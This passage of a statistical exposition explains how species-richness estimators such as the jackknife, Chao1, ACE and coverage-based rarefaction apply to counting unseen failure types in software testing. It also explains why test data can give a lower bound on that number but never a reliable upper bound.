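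The ceilings matter most when the data are sparse. For Mao and Lindsay's gene data, with 1,825 genes seen, the first- and second-order jackknives give totals of about 3,260 and 4,440 genes. Even the second-order ceiling of 5,475 is below both Chao1's estimate of 5,890 and the lower bound of 7,392 that Mao and Lindsay preferred.

Going to higher orders raises the ceiling but makes the estimate less stable. Burnham and Overton gave formulas up to the fifth order, all of them weighted sums of the frequency counts. After many runs the fifth-order jackknife is

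S_obs + 5f_1 − 10f_2 + 10f_3 − 5f_4 + f_5,

so one doubleton more or less changes the answer by nine. For the system with 100 types, the average estimate and its standard deviation from one test campaign to the next are as follows.

| Order | Average estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (S_obs) | 33.2 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 41.2 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 45.4 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 47.3 | 10.8 |
| 4 | 47.5 | 17.2 |
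| 5 | 46.9 | 27.2 |

The average stops rising by the third order, at less than half the true number, while the standard deviation keeps growing by more than half at each step. Bunge and Fitzpatrick (1993), in *Estimating the Number of Species*, cite a general result by Doss and Sethuraman that explains the growing standard deviation in the second column. When no unbiased estimator exists, reducing the bias of a biased one necessarily increases its variance. They also cite Warren Esty, who studied the number of dies used to strike ancient coins and thought the jackknife "should not be used" because it relies on a very inaccurate polynomial approximation.

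Users of the jackknife have to choose its order. In *Robust estimation of population size when capture probabilities vary among animals*, Burnham and Overton proposed testing each order against the next and stopping when the difference is no longer statistically significant. For the tester with 8 singletons and 4 doubletons, the first- and second-order estimates differ by 4, which is about 1.2 standard errors, so the procedure stops at the first order and gives 41. The test is a sensible guard against noise, but it gives no information about types too rare to affect either estimate. In *Coverage-Adjusted Estimators for Mark-Recapture in Heterogeneous Populations*, Ashbridge and Goudie (2000) found a smaller problem. When the test rejects the fourth order, Burnham and Overton advise picking whichever of the first three seems most appropriate, which a computer program can't do.

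The jackknife can still do well when few types are nearly undetectable. In *Reachable Coverage*, Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues found that it had less bias and variance than the other estimators they tried on fuzzing data with a known answer.

### From coverage to a number of types

If every failure type has the same detection probability, a tester who has seen 60% of the types has also seen 60% of the total detection probability. Sample coverage, C, is then equal to S_obs/S, so

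S = S_obs/C.

This approach is attractive because coverage is much easier to estimate than richness. Darroch and Ratcliff studied the estimator in 1980 and, according to Bunge and Fitzpatrick, found it nearly as precise as maximum likelihood when the types are equally likely.

In the running example, the coverage is 96.4%, so the estimated number of types is 33.2/0.964 = 34.5. The formula accounts for only one or two of the 67 unseen types because the types are far from equally likely.

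It is easy to say exactly what is missing from the formula. Write p̄ for the average detection probability of all S types, so that the total is S p̄. The unseen types hold a share of that total equal to 1 − C. Multiplying by S gives

S × C = S_obs + Σ (1 − p_i/p̄),

where the sum runs over the unseen types only. An unseen type of average probability adds nothing to the sum, and a type that testing almost never triggers adds nearly 1. On average the sum is never negative, because types with low probabilities are more likely to be unseen. With expected counts, S_obs/C is therefore a genuine lower bound, though a weak one. In the example the sum comes to 63.2, and (33.2 + 63.2)/0.964 is 100, as it should be.

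A tester can't calculate the sum, because it involves the unseen types. Chao and Shen-Ming Lee proposed an approximation in 1992. They replaced the sum with γ²f_1, where γ is the coefficient of variation of the detection probabilities over all S types, seen and unseen. Dividing by C gives their estimator,

S_obs/C + γ²f_1/C.

The approximation comes from expanding the sum around the average detection rate, λ̄. The expected value of the sum is Σ(1 − λ_i/λ̄)e^(−λ_i), now taken over all S types. When the rates are all close to λ̄, e^(−λ_i) is close to e^(−λ̄)(1 − (λ_i − λ̄)). Substituting this gives e^(−λ̄) Σ(λ_i − λ̄)²/λ̄, which equals γ² × Sλ̄e^(−λ̄), and Sλ̄e^(−λ̄) is about the expected number of singletons. The result is also exact when the rates follow a gamma distribution, a common family of smooth distributions, no matter how widely the rates vary. Chao, Yip and Lin (1996), in *Estimating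 the Number of Species via a Martingale Estimating Function*, write the error as a remainder term and treat it as negligible, citing a proof for the corresponding family of probabilities that add up to 1.

The rates in the running example do not follow a gamma distribution, and the remainder is large. The average rate is 2.206 and γ² is 3.15, so the correction term γ²f_1 is 25.1, but the exact sum is 63.2. Even a tester who knew the true coefficient of variation would get an estimate of only about 60. The coefficient of variation mostly measures how far the common types lie above the average. A type with λ = 0.01 and one with λ = 0.0001 both lie about 2.2 below the average, so they add almost the same amount to γ², even though the second would take a hundred times as many runs to find.

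### Estimating the coefficient of variation

In practice a tester has to estimate γ as well, and this makes the shortfall worse. By definition,

γ² = S Σλ_i² / (Σλ_i)² − 1.

The two sums are easy to estimate. The total number of detections, counting repeats, is about Σλ_i, and Σk(k − 1)f_k is about Σλ_i². In the example these come to 221 and 2,020. The sixty rare types contribute only 0.6 to the first and 0.006 to the second, so missing most of them barely affects either estimate.

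But the formula also contains S, the number the tester is looking for. Chao and Lee replace it with S_obs/C, which in effect assumes at this step that all types are equally likely. With S = 100 the formula gives γ² = 3.15, but with S_obs/C = 34.5 it gives 0.43. The lower value reflects the spread among about 35 types, nearly all of which the tester has seen, and leaves out the sixty that differ most from the rest. With γ² = 0.43, the Chao–Lee estimate is 38.0.

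Chao and Lee reported, in a sentence that Bunge and Fitzpatrick quote, that their estimates were "generally biased downward due to the underestimation of" the coefficient of variation. Bunge and Fitzpatrick still made the estimator their provisional choice when precise information about the population is lacking, but they said that every method they reviewed had drawbacks serious enough to cast doubt on conclusions drawn from it. Chao and colleagues stated that, for the family of distributions they considered, the estimate converges on the true number as the population and the sample grow if the coefficient of variation is known or can be determined from the data. Otherwise, convergence is not guaranteed.

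Their simulations show how much the estimates depend on the rarest types. Each population had 100 species, and they drew 200 samples of 100 or 200 individuals from it. These are the average coverage-based estimates for three of the populations.

| Species probabilities | True γ | Estimate from 100 individuals | Estimate from 200 individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to 1/i (Zipf's law) | 2.25 | 89 | 100 |
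| Negative binomial, highly variable | 0.93 | 79 | 88 |
| Negative binomial, less variable | 0.43 | 95 | 98 |

The population with by far the largest coefficient of variation gave the right answer from 200 individuals, and the one with γ = 0.93 did not. Under Zipf's law, the 100th species is a hundred times rarer than the first, but it still has about a fifth of the average probability, so a sample of 200 has a fair chance of including it. In the second row's distribution, about one species in nine can be expected to have less than a tenth of the average probability. A large γ is therefore not a serious problem when it comes from a few very common types, because the error comes from types with probabilities near zero, which γ measures badly.

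### ACE, ICE and their modified versions

Very common types can also distort the estimate, since they dominate both sums in the formula for γ² but provide no information about what is still unseen. Chao and colleagues therefore recommend applying the coverage formula only to types that appear at most ten times, then adding the number of more frequent types without correction. The limit of ten is a rule of thumb from earlier simulations and the default in the software documented in Wang's *Coverage-based estimators for species richness*.

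Ecologists know the result as ACE, the abundance-based coverage estimator, or ICE, the incidence-based version for traps and other sampling units. Chao and Colwell credit both names to Chazdon and colleagues in 1998. Testers who count runs technically use ICE, but the two differ so little after a thousand runs that ACE can stand for both. If S_freq is the number of types seen more than ten times, S_inf the number seen one to ten times, and Z the total number of detections of these infrequent types, then

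ACE = S_freq + S_inf/C + γ²f_1/C, with C = 1 − f_1/Z,

and the estimate of γ² is

(S_inf/C) × Σk(k − 1)f_k / (Z(Z − 1)) − 1,

or zero if this is negative. The sum runs from k = 1 to 10. ICE has almost the same formula for γ², with a small adjustment for the number of sampling units. If every infrequent type is a singleton, C is zero and the estimator breaks down, in which case Gotelli and Colwell advise using the bias-corrected form of Chao1 instead.

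In the running example, the expected counts give 24.9 infrequent types and 8.3 frequent ones. The infrequent types include more than half of the twenty common ones, which appear ten times on average and so often fall just inside the limit. The coverage of the infrequent types is 92.9%. Dividing 24.9 by this coverage gives 26.8, the correction for unequal probabilities adds 4.1, and adding the 8.3 frequent types brings the total to 39.2. This is slightly below Chao1's 41.7, although ACE uses ten frequency counts and Chao1 uses two.

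ACE-1, a modified version of ACE, "provides further bias correction", in Wang's words. The weak point in ACE's estimate of γ² is that it uses S_inf/C in place of the true number of infrequent types. ACE-1 substitutes ACE's own, higher estimate, recalculates γ² and uses the new value in the same formula. ICE-1 does the same for ICE. In the running example, the correction raises γ² from 0.47 to 0.70 and the total from 39.2 to 41.1. If a tester kept repeating the step with the latest estimate, the total would settle at 42.8. Recalculation cannot recover the sixty rare types because they contribute so little to f_1 and the other counts.

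Ashbridge and Goudie used coverage in a different way to estimate richness. If the detection probabilities p_i were known, each observed type could be counted as 1/(1 − (1 − p_i)^n) types, the reciprocal of its chance of being seen in n runs, and the total would be right on average. In 1969 W. Scott Overton suggested estimating p_i by the observed frequency Y_i/n, where Y_i is the number of runs in which the type appeared. This frequency is too high on average for the types that are observed, so Ashbridge and Goudie multiply it by the estimated coverage. Their estimator gives 38.9 in the running example. It can still be too low because it gives too little weight to rare types that have appeared. Suppose a type expected to appear 0.01 times in 1,000 runs has appeared once. It should count as about 100 types, but the estimator puts its expected number of appearances at 0.96 and counts it as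 1.6.

### Estimates above the true number

Neither the jackknife nor the Chao–Lee estimator is guaranteed to give a lower bound, even without sampling error. If every failure type has λ = 2, the first-order jackknife applied to the expected counts gives 113.5% of the true number, while Chao1 is exact. In the system of 25 types on which iChao1 gave 27, the second-order jackknife and ACE both give about 28.

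The Chao–Lee formula can overshoot by much more than that. Mao and Lindsay compared several estimators on their gene data, treating the fitted mixing distribution as the truth. Under that distribution, there are 3.07 unseen genes for every gene seen. Darroch and Ratcliff's estimator, S_obs/C, gives a ratio of 1.25, which is 41% of the true figure, while the Chao–Lee formula gives 4.49, which is 46% too high. The Chao–Lee estimate of the total number of genes is about 10,000, which is 35% above the true value of about 7,430.

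The correction for heterogeneity causes the excess. A few genes appeared more than twenty times, which makes the estimated γ² large. The formula multiplies γ² by f_1/C, which is also large because most of the genes were singletons and coverage was only 45%. The correction term alone comes to nearly 5,900 genes, more than three times the number seen.

Mao and Lindsay used the formula without a limit on frequency. Setting aside the nine genes that appeared more than ten times lowers the estimate from the same counts to about 6,650, which lies between Chao1 and their preferred lower bound. ACE-1 then raises it to about 9,550. Without the limit, the ACE-1 correction would give about 23,000 genes, and repeating it would increase the estimate indefinitely. The correction would leave the estimate unchanged only at about −720. Mao and Lindsay's comparison includes an estimator equal to that value,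 and they report that it was negative.

So the further correction is too weak to matter in the example with 100 failure types and far too strong for the genes. A tester cannot reliably tell from the counts which situation applies.

### Comparing two test campaigns at equal coverage

Coverage is more dependable for a question that doesn't require S at all. A tester may want to know whether one test campaign has turned up a wider variety of failures than another. Comparing the raw counts is unfair if one campaign was longer. Ecologists solve this with rarefaction, which cuts the larger sample down to the size of the smaller one. Gotelli and Colwell describe it as taking random subsets of the sample and averaging the number of species in them. For a subset of t runs out of n, the average number of failure types is

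S_obs − Σ C(n − Y_i, t)/C(n, t),

where C(n, t) is again the number of ways to choose t runs out of n. The sum runs over the observed types, and each term is the chance that a type appears in none of the t runs. The calculation only ever looks backwards, at samples smaller than the one the tester has, so it involves no guess about unseen types.

Two test campaigns with the same number of runs can differ in how complete they are. Suppose a tester runs the system with 100 failure types in a weaker configuration that halves every detection probability. After 1,000 runs, the tester would expect to see 28.0 types, compared with 33.2 in the original configuration. Ordinary rarefaction leaves these counts unchanged because both campaigns have 1,000 runs, so the weaker configuration appears to have fewer failure types. Both configurations have the same 100 types, but the weaker one's campaign is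 less complete, with a coverage of 93.6% instead of 96.4%.

In 2012 Chao and Lou Jost proposed cutting samples down to equal coverage instead of equal size. The tester estimates what the coverage would have been after only t runs, using

1 − Σ (Y_i/Z) × C(n − Y_i, t)/C(n − 1, t),

where Z is now the total number of detections of all types. With t = n − 1 this becomes the familiar 1 − f_1/Z. The tester then finds the t at which the more complete campaign had the same coverage as the other, and compares the numbers of types at that point. In the example the original configuration had a coverage of 93.6% after 500 runs, when it too would have shown 28.0 types, so the comparison correctly finds no difference.

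Cutting a sample down discards information, and a tester can avoid some of this loss by extrapolating the less complete campaign to a higher coverage. The extrapolation requires an estimate of the number of unseen types, normally Chao's. Chao and Colwell maintain that the extrapolation can guide a fair comparison even when the estimate of S is too low, because it need not go all the way to S. Colwell (2012) found that such extrapolations give reasonable results up to about two or three times the original sample size. Rarefaction also requires comparable sampling methods. Gotelli and Colwell warn against comparing two different communities when each was sampled with a different kind of trap, and the same warning would apply to two programs tested with different fuzzers.

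Two systems that have shown nearly the same number of failure types at equal coverage may still have very different totals. After 1,000 runs, the system with 100 failure types has 96.4% coverage and has shown 33.2 types. A system with only the forty common and occasional types reaches the same coverage after about 926 runs, when it has shown 32.1.

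## Why test data cannot give an upper bound on the number of types

A tester who knows that an estimate may be far too low will also want an upper bound, a number that the true number of failure types almost certainly does not exceed. Good settled for a lower bound because there could nearly always be "a very large number of extremely rare species". Bunge and Fitzpatrick, whose review contains the remark, came to the same view after surveying more than 120 earlier publications. Mao and Lindsay later proved it as a theorem.

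### Types that almost never appear

Suppose the system with 100 failure types had another 1,000, each with a detection probability of 10^(−8). Over 1,000 runs each added type has λ = 0.00001, so the expected number of detections from all 1,000 is 0.01. In 99% of test campaigns none of them appears, and the tester's list is the same as it would have been without them. A million added types with p = 10^(−11) would also produce 0.01 expected detections. The true number of failure types could therefore be 100, 1,100 or 1,000,100, with almost no effect on the data. More runs don't provide an upper bound, because for any number of runs there are detection probabilities low enough to give the same result.

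Mao and Lindsay work with the odds that a type is unseen, θ = E(f_0)/E(S_obs), which is about 2 in the running example. They replace a small share π of the observed types with types from a new group, all with the same very low rate η. This changes the probabilities of the different frequencies (seen once, seen twice and so on) by at most 2π in total. But a type with rate η has odds of 1/(e^η − 1), or roughly 1/η, of being unseen, so the overall odds become

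(1 − π)θ + π/(e^η − 1).

If π = s and η = s², then as s shrinks, the change in the data, which is at most 2s, goes to zero, while the odds grow like 1/s. With s = 0.001, one observed type in a thousand comes from the new group, and the odds rise from 2 to about 1,002. There would then be about 33,000 unseen types in addition to the 33 on the tester's list.

A quantity is discontinuous if an arbitrarily small change in what it depends on can make it jump. Mao and Lindsay prove that the odds of being unseen, θ, are discontinuous at every possible distribution of the data. They also prove that θ is still identifiable in their Poisson model, so someone who knew the distribution of the frequencies exactly could calculate it, just as the exact expected counts were enough to recover all 100 types in the running example. But any error in that distribution, however small, leaves θ without an upper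 limit.

A million nearly undetectable failure types would barely change the results of the next thousand runs. Eriksson notes in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (2026) that predicting how many bugs people will encounter in a given period is a different problem from estimating how many exist.

### Why a valid upper limit is usually infinite

Suppose someone claims that a rule for calculating an upper limit from the frequency counts gives a limit of at least S in 95% of campaigns, whatever the system. On the system with a million extra types, the limit must then be at least 1,000,100 in 95% of campaigns. Removing the million types changes at most 1% of campaigns. So on the original system, which has 100 types, the rule must still give a limit of at least 1,000,100 in at least 94% of campaigns.

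The same argument works for any number of added types, so the limit must exceed every finite number in at least 94% of campaigns. Making the added types rarer brings the 1% as close to zero as we like. A rule whose guarantee holds for every system must therefore give an infinite upper limit in at least 95% of campaigns on a system with 100 types.

No rule that always gives a finite upper limit on the number of types can be reliable in every case, because there could be so many more types, each so rare, that the limit would almost always be too low. Mao and Lindsay prove the corresponding result for the odds. If an interval always has a finite upper end, there are distributions for which its chance of containing the true value is as close to zero as one likes. The 95% interval calculated from Chao's formula, 35 to 71 types, is of this kind.

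Their theorem is slightly weaker than the argument above for the number of types itself, because the number of types seen carries a little information about S under their mixture model. Their formula implies that the upper limit in the running example must be infinite in at least about 85% of campaigns. This percentage falls as testing detects a larger share of the types. If testing were certain to detect every type and there were 64 or more of them, the theorem would no longer require any 95% limit to be infinite.

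Correcting the bias does not solve the problem either. Mao and Lindsay show that if a sequence of estimators reduces the bias in θ to zero for all distributions near the true one, the spread of the estimates must grow without bound somewhere among those distributions.

Lower limits avoid this problem because removing a large share of the types needed to explain the data would change the data noticeably, whereas adding nearly undetectable types would barely change them. To find a valid lower limit, Mao and Lindsay take the smallest odds among all distributions of rates that agree with the observed frequencies to within a margin for sampling error. The odds among those same distributions have no upper bound. For the cholera outbreak, the lower 95% limit on the odds is 0.25, or about 69 affected households, compared with their estimate of 88. For the gene data, it is 1.41, or about 4,400 genes,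 compared with 7,392. The limits are so much lower than the estimates because the method has to allow for every distribution.

### Identical data from different populations

Biologists often trap animals on only a few nights, and with so few nights, even data on an unlimited number of animals would not determine the size of the population. *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities* (Link, 2003) shows that reasonable models can predict essentially the same captures from populations of very different sizes. *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models* (Link, 2004) gives worked examples and explains how to construct them.

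If an animal has chance p of being caught in each of T trials, the binomial formula gives its chance of being caught exactly x times. For any x from 1 to T, this formula expands into a sum of terms in powers of p, from p^x to p^T. The expected number of animals caught x times therefore depends only on the population's averages of p, p², …, p^T, which statisticians call the first T moments. The chance of never being caught, (1 − p)^T, expands into terms in p through p^T plus a constant term of 1.

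If all T moments of one distribution are the same multiple of those of another, the two distributions predict the same proportions of captured animals caught once, twice and more often, but different shares of animals that escape capture. The table gives four pairs of distributions. Within each pair, the predicted proportions among captured animals match exactly in three cases and very nearly in the five-trial case.

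| Trials | Detection probabilities | Unseen per 100 seen | Alternative | Unseen per 100 seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Two groups, 0.25 and 0.75 | 31 | Beta | 97 |
| 5 | Logit-normal | 83 | Beta | 156 |
| 6 | Three groups, 0.16, 0.45 and 0.69 | 15 | Uniform from 0.0085 to 0.76 | 22 |
| 9 | Uniform from 0 to 1 | 11 | Polynomial curve, high near zero | 19 |

Another statistician, Richard Huggins, had looked at whether the problem would go away if every animal had some minimum chance of capture. Link's six-trial pair answered this open question by showing that it would not. Every animal in the pair has at least a 5% chance of being caught at least once. Both populations produce 23.1% single captures, 22.9% double captures and so on up to 3.4% for all six trials, yet the estimates of the unseen differ by almost half.

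The five-trial pair is the most worrying in practice, because biologists use both models. The beta model draws each animal's probability of detection from a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, while the logit-normal model assumes that the logarithm of the odds of detection follows a normal distribution. The logit-normal model predicts that 38.1% of the captured animals turn up once, 23.1% twice, 16.5% three times, 12.8% four times and 9.5% five times. The beta model's figures are all within 0.1 percentage points of these, so telling the two apart would take an enormous sample, but the beta model implies nearly twice as many unseen animals.

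Link agrees that nobody would think of fitting the polynomial curve in the nine-trial pair. If that curve were the true distribution, an analyst would therefore reasonably fit a uniform distribution, find that it matched the data perfectly, and never learn that the estimate of the number unseen was 42% too low.

In theory, a tester with 1,000 runs can tell more distributions apart, since two distributions would have to match in 1,000 moments to give exactly the same proportions. But a tester with 33 observed types can fail to distinguish distributions that match only approximately, as the example of the million added types shows.

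### Fixing the family, or using the number seen

Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini (2006) replied in *On Identifiability in Capture–Recapture Models* that the problem disappears if the analyst assumes a suitable family of distributions. They proved that two distributions give the same data only if their moments are proportional, so the problem does not arise in a family where no two members have proportional moments. Beta distributions meet this condition with three or more trials, and uniform distributions from 0 to some upper value meet it with two or more. Populations made up of at most m groups, each with its own detection probability, require at least 2m trials.

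The four-trial pair in the table comes from Link's reply to Holzmann and colleagues. Four trials are enough to identify a beta distribution or a two-group distribution once the family is known. Yet a two-group population of 256 and a beta population of 384 both give an expected 195 captured animals, with those caught once, twice, three times and four times in the ratio 28:18:12:7. Statistical criteria for choosing between models cannot help, because they are based on how well the models fit the captured animals, and these two fit equally well.

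Holzmann and colleagues had also suggested that analysts who do not want to assume a family might prefer a nonparametric method such as the jackknife. Link objected that the jackknife has its own assumption, the series in 1/n, and that hardly anyone knows which populations satisfy it. No population made up of a finite number of groups does, which rules out the running example, with its three groups. A beta distribution satisfies it only if its first parameter is a whole number. Link also pointed out that, after many runs, the jackknife of order k amounts to fitting the lowest-degree polynomial through the counts f_1 to f_k and using its value at zero as the estimate of f_0. There is no general reason why f_0 should lie on that curve.

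Link concluded that without strong assumptions the counts provide "essentially nothing" about f_0. Mao (2008), in *On the Nonidentifiability of Population Sizes*, considered this too pessimistic, because the counts do give a lower bound. The sharpest lower bound is the smallest number of unseen animals, or failure types, under any distribution that produces the same proportions among those seen. For the four-trial pair it is 31 per 100 seen, which is exactly the number in the two-group population. The beta population has 97 unseen animals, and the data account for 31 of them but contain no information about the other 66.

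Mao illustrates the point with a real data set of 271 individuals, of whom 187 appeared once, 56 twice and 28 three times in three trials. A population with two groups fits these counts exactly. If each member of the harder-to-detect group has probability p = 0.23 of being detected in each trial, there are 209 unseen individuals. If p = 0.17, there are 297. Extending the calculation to smaller values still gives an exact fit, with about 5,000 unseen at p = 0.01 and about 50,000 at p = 0.001. The sharpest lower bound is 208, which is also what Chao's formula gives for three trials.

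A lower bound can still be useful. Mao imagines a study that has identified 20,000 people in Los Angeles who inject drugs. The total lies between 20,000 and the city's population, which is known from a census and not from the study. It would help public health officials to know with 95% confidence that the true number is at least 30,000.

Farcomeni and Tardella (2012), in *Identifiability and inferential issues in capture-recapture experiments with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, used the number of animals seen as additional data. The usual analysis treats this number as fixed and fits only the proportions among those seen. But the number seen varies around its average of 195, with a standard deviation of about 7 for the population of 256 and about 10 for the population of 384. The population size is therefore formally identifiable, because the two populations give different distributions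 for the complete data.

A study yields only one count of animals seen, and nobody can judge a spread from one number. Farcomeni and Tardella simulated both populations and chose whichever had the higher likelihood, meaning the probability of the observed data under that population. They chose correctly in 76% of cases when the true population was 256, but in only 41% when it was 384. Link pointed out to them that if the analyst does not already know that the size must be 256 or 384, the two-group distribution always has the higher likelihood because it has fewer unseen animals.

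Farcomeni and Tardella accept that their method does not recover the true population size. They prove that, if all capture probabilities are bounded away from 0 and 1, their estimate of the unseen share converges to the sharpest lower bound as the population grows. In return, their estimate is more stable than the usual one. In simulations with 100 animals and 18 different distributions, the usual method put the unseen share above 95% in 6% to 38% of samples, depending on the distribution, while theirs did so in at most 5%.

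In *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021) consider formal identifiability misleading here, because the analyst is using one observation, the number seen, to estimate two unknowns, the population size and the share unseen. One would expect to see 100 animals from a population of 200 with half unseen, or from 10,000 with 99% unseen. The likelihood is highest for a population of exactly 100 with none unseen, and it declines gradually across such combinations as the assumed population increases.

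### What a known smallest probability buys

The argument for infinite limits depends on being able to make the added types as rare as necessary. Suppose instead that the tester knows that every failure type has a detection probability of at least p_min. Each unseen type then adds at least p_min to the missing mass, so

f_0 ≤ missing mass / p_min.

In the running example, the missing mass is 0.00796. A tester who somehow knew that no type was rarer than one in 100,000 runs could divide the missing mass by 0.00001 and conclude that there were at most about 800 unseen types, when there are actually 67. In practice the tester has only an estimate of the missing mass, f_1/n. A limit with guaranteed confidence would have to use an upper confidence limit on the missing mass instead of that estimate, so it would be somewhat higher.

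The bound is loose because it allows all the missing mass to belong to types with the lowest permitted probability, whereas more than 90% of it belongs to the occasional types. The higher frequency counts give some information about how this mass is divided among types. If the tester knew the expected values of f_1, f_2 and f_3 exactly, the largest possible number of unseen types would fall from about 800 to 132, of which 126 would have the lowest permitted rate and six a rate of about 1.1. Real counts are much less helpful. With 8 singletons, 4 doubletons and 2 types seen three times, the same calculation gives 274. With only one type seen three times, it gives no bound, because no set of detection rates fits the counts exactly.

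The bound depends on p_min, which the tester can't get from the results. If p_min were 10^(−7) instead of 10^(−5), the bound would be about 80,000. Sometimes the test method supplies a value. For example, if each run gives a program one 32-bit number chosen uniformly at random, and the program always responds to a given number in the same way, then any failure type that can occur has a probability of at least one in 4.3 billion. With a missing mass of 0.008, that minimum still allows about 34 million unseen types.

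A known minimum limits S without determining it, as Link's six-trial pair demonstrates. Wu and Yang (2015), in *Chebyshev polynomials, moment matching, and optimal estimation of the unseen*, worked out how much data it takes to do better. In their model every draw yields one species, and each species has a probability of at least 1/k, so there can be at most k species. They prove that the number of draws needed to estimate S to within εk, with a 90% chance of success for every such population, is of the order of

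(k / log k) × log²(1/ε).

With many more than k log k draws, all the species will almost certainly have appeared, and the tester need only count them. With fewer draws, but still many more than k/log k, a good estimator can be accurate even though many species are missing from the sample. With draws on the order of k/log k or fewer, no estimator is reliable for all populations.

Their estimator is a weighted sum of the frequency counts, and its construction shows why the minimum probability, 1/k, matters. On average, a species with probability p adds 1 + e^(−np)P(p) to the estimate, where P is a polynomial that depends on the chosen weights. Ideally P would be zero for every p, so that each species counted exactly once. But an unseen species adds nothing, so P(0) must be −1. P therefore has to rise from −1 at p = 0 to nearly zero at p = 1/k, then stay close to zero until species are common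 enough to count directly. The Chebyshev polynomials in the paper's title do this better than any others of the same degree. Species much rarer than 1/k fall where P is near −1, so the estimate leaves them out almost entirely.

Wu and Yang used the same technique as Link to prove that no other method could do much better. They constructed two populations that have different numbers of species but the same first L moments, where L is of the order of log k, and showed that samples from the two would be too similar to tell apart.

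In the running example, the nearest equivalent of a draw is a detection. A rare type accounts for about one detection in 22,000, so k is 22,000 and k/log k is about 2,200 detections, while the tester has about 221. Ten times as much testing would only bring the tester to the edge of the range where accurate estimation becomes possible. The theorem's error is also measured against k, not S, and 1% of k is 220 types, more than twice as many as the system has. To be sure of coming within a few types of the truth, whatever the population, the tester would need something like k log k detections. That would take about a million runs, by which point all 100 types would almost certainly have appeared.

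The method works best where the minimum probability is known. In one experiment, Wu and Yang drew words at random from *Hamlet*, which has about 32,000 words in total, so no word can have a probability below 1/32,000. In another, they drew paragraphs from twenty years of the *New York Times*, which contained about a billion words, two million of them distinct. A sample of 20% of the paragraphs gave an estimate within about 10% of the true number of distinct words.

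There is no such minimum probability for the words Shakespeare knew. His complete works contain 31,534 distinct words, and Wu and Yang assumed that each word he knew had a probability of at least one divided by the number of words in English, which they took as 600,000 to 1,000,000. Their estimates of his vocabulary ranged from 63,148 to 73,460 words. But the size of the language limits how many words he could have known, not how rarely he used each one. He might have known thousands of words that he was likely to use less than once in a million words, and the estimate would miss most of them.

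### The cost of choosing a family

A tester who assumes a family of distributions, such as the beta or the gamma, gets a finite estimate and confidence interval without specifying a smallest probability for a type. The family's formula links the number of very rare types to the number of more common ones, so the observed types determine the whole fitted curve, including the part near zero probability, where there are no data.

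The gamma family shows how much can depend on this link. A gamma distribution fitted to the running example's expected numbers of observed types, detections and singletons gives a total of about 62 types. One fitted to the expected values of f_1, f_2 and f_3 gives about 44. The true total is 100. Sixty of those types are rare, and they add so little to the expected counts that both estimates would hardly change if there were instead 6,000 rare types, each a hundred times rarer. A confidence interval based on either fit would allow for chance variation in the counts but not for the possibility that the rates don't follow a gamma distribution.

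A good fit cannot confirm that a model family is right, although a poor fit can sometimes show that it is wrong. Link's beta and logit-normal models, for example, fit the same data almost equally well. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues therefore want analysts to separate two questions that they usually treat as one. The first is whether a model describes the observed individuals, which analysts can test with the data. The second is how the unobserved individuals relate to the observed ones, which they can answer only from knowledge of the subject. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues argue that nobody should publish an estimate of the total from a particular data set if nobody can justify an answer to the second question for it.

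## What a long tail of nearly undetectable types does to the estimates

Test data cannot rule out a large number of very rare failure types. Two changes to the running example, one to the system and one to the length of the test campaign, show how such types would affect the figures a tester calculates.

### Ten times as many rare types

Suppose we replace the sixty rare types, each with p = 0.00001, with 600 types, each with p = 0.000001. The system then has 640 failure types instead of 100. The detection probabilities of the rare group still sum to 0.0006, so 1,000 runs should still produce about 0.6 detections from it. The table gives expected counts after 1,000 runs for these two systems and for a third, which has 6,000 rare types, each with p = 0.0000001.

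| Rare types | p of each | True total | Types seen | f_1 | f_2 | Chao1 total | Second-order jackknife |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.00001 | 100 | 33.24 | 7.961 | 3.727 | 41.74 | 45.43 |
| 600 | 0.000001 | 640 | 33.24 | 7.966 | 3.724 | 41.76 | 45.45 |
| 6,000 | 0.0000001 | 6,040 | 33.24 | 7.967 | 3.724 | 41.76 | 45.45 |

Across the three systems, the true total grows sixtyfold, while the Chao1 total rises by only 0.02. The Chao1 estimate of the number of unseen types is 13% of the true number in the first system, 1.4% in the second and 0.14% in the third.

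The tester could tell these systems apart only by seeing some rare type twice, which happens in about three in 1,000 campaigns with the 60 types and three in 10,000 with the 600.

### Ten times as many runs

If the tester makes 10,000 runs with the original 100 types, about 46 types appear, which is more than the total of 42 that Chao1 gave after 1,000 runs. Chao1 now gives a total of about 92, based on expected counts.

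| Runs | Types seen | Chao1 total on expected counts | Chance of no doubletons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 33.2 | 41.7 | 2% |
| 5,000 | 42.8 | 46.3 | 16% |
| 7,000 | 44.0 | 58.0 | 55% |
| 10,000 | 45.7 | 92.4 | 73% |
| 20,000 | 50.9 | 100.0 | 37% |

The jump comes when the occasional types stop being singletons and doubletons. After 10,000 runs, each of them has appeared about ten times, and nearly all the remaining singletons are rare types. Chao1 is exact when all types have the same rate, as the rare types do. The estimate is still nearly eight too low because there is a 4% chance that one of the twenty occasional types has appeared exactly twice. This adds 0.05 to the expected number of doubletons, which would otherwise be 0.27.

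No tester can observe a third of a doubleton, though. In 73% of campaigns there are none, so the tester has to use the bias-corrected form, f_1(f_1 − 1)/2. With all forty easier types already seen and f_1 rare types seen once each, the estimated total comes to

40 + f_1(f_1 + 1)/2.

Five singletons, a typical number, give an estimate of 55. Three give 46 and eight give 76, and neither result would be unusual. The estimate averages about 61 over all campaigns, and only about 4% of campaigns produce one as high as 92. Applying the formula to expected counts therefore makes the recovery look much better than it would from a single list of failures.

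For the system with 640 types, the expected counts after 10,000 runs give an estimated total of 282, three times the estimate for the system with 100 types. But a tester who finds six singletons and no doubletons, an ordinary result in both systems, will report 61 for either one.

### Tails that thin out gradually

In the running example, the detection probabilities of the occasional and rare types differ by a factor of a hundred. If the probabilities decline gradually instead, some undiscovered types will always be close to being found, no matter how long the tester continues.

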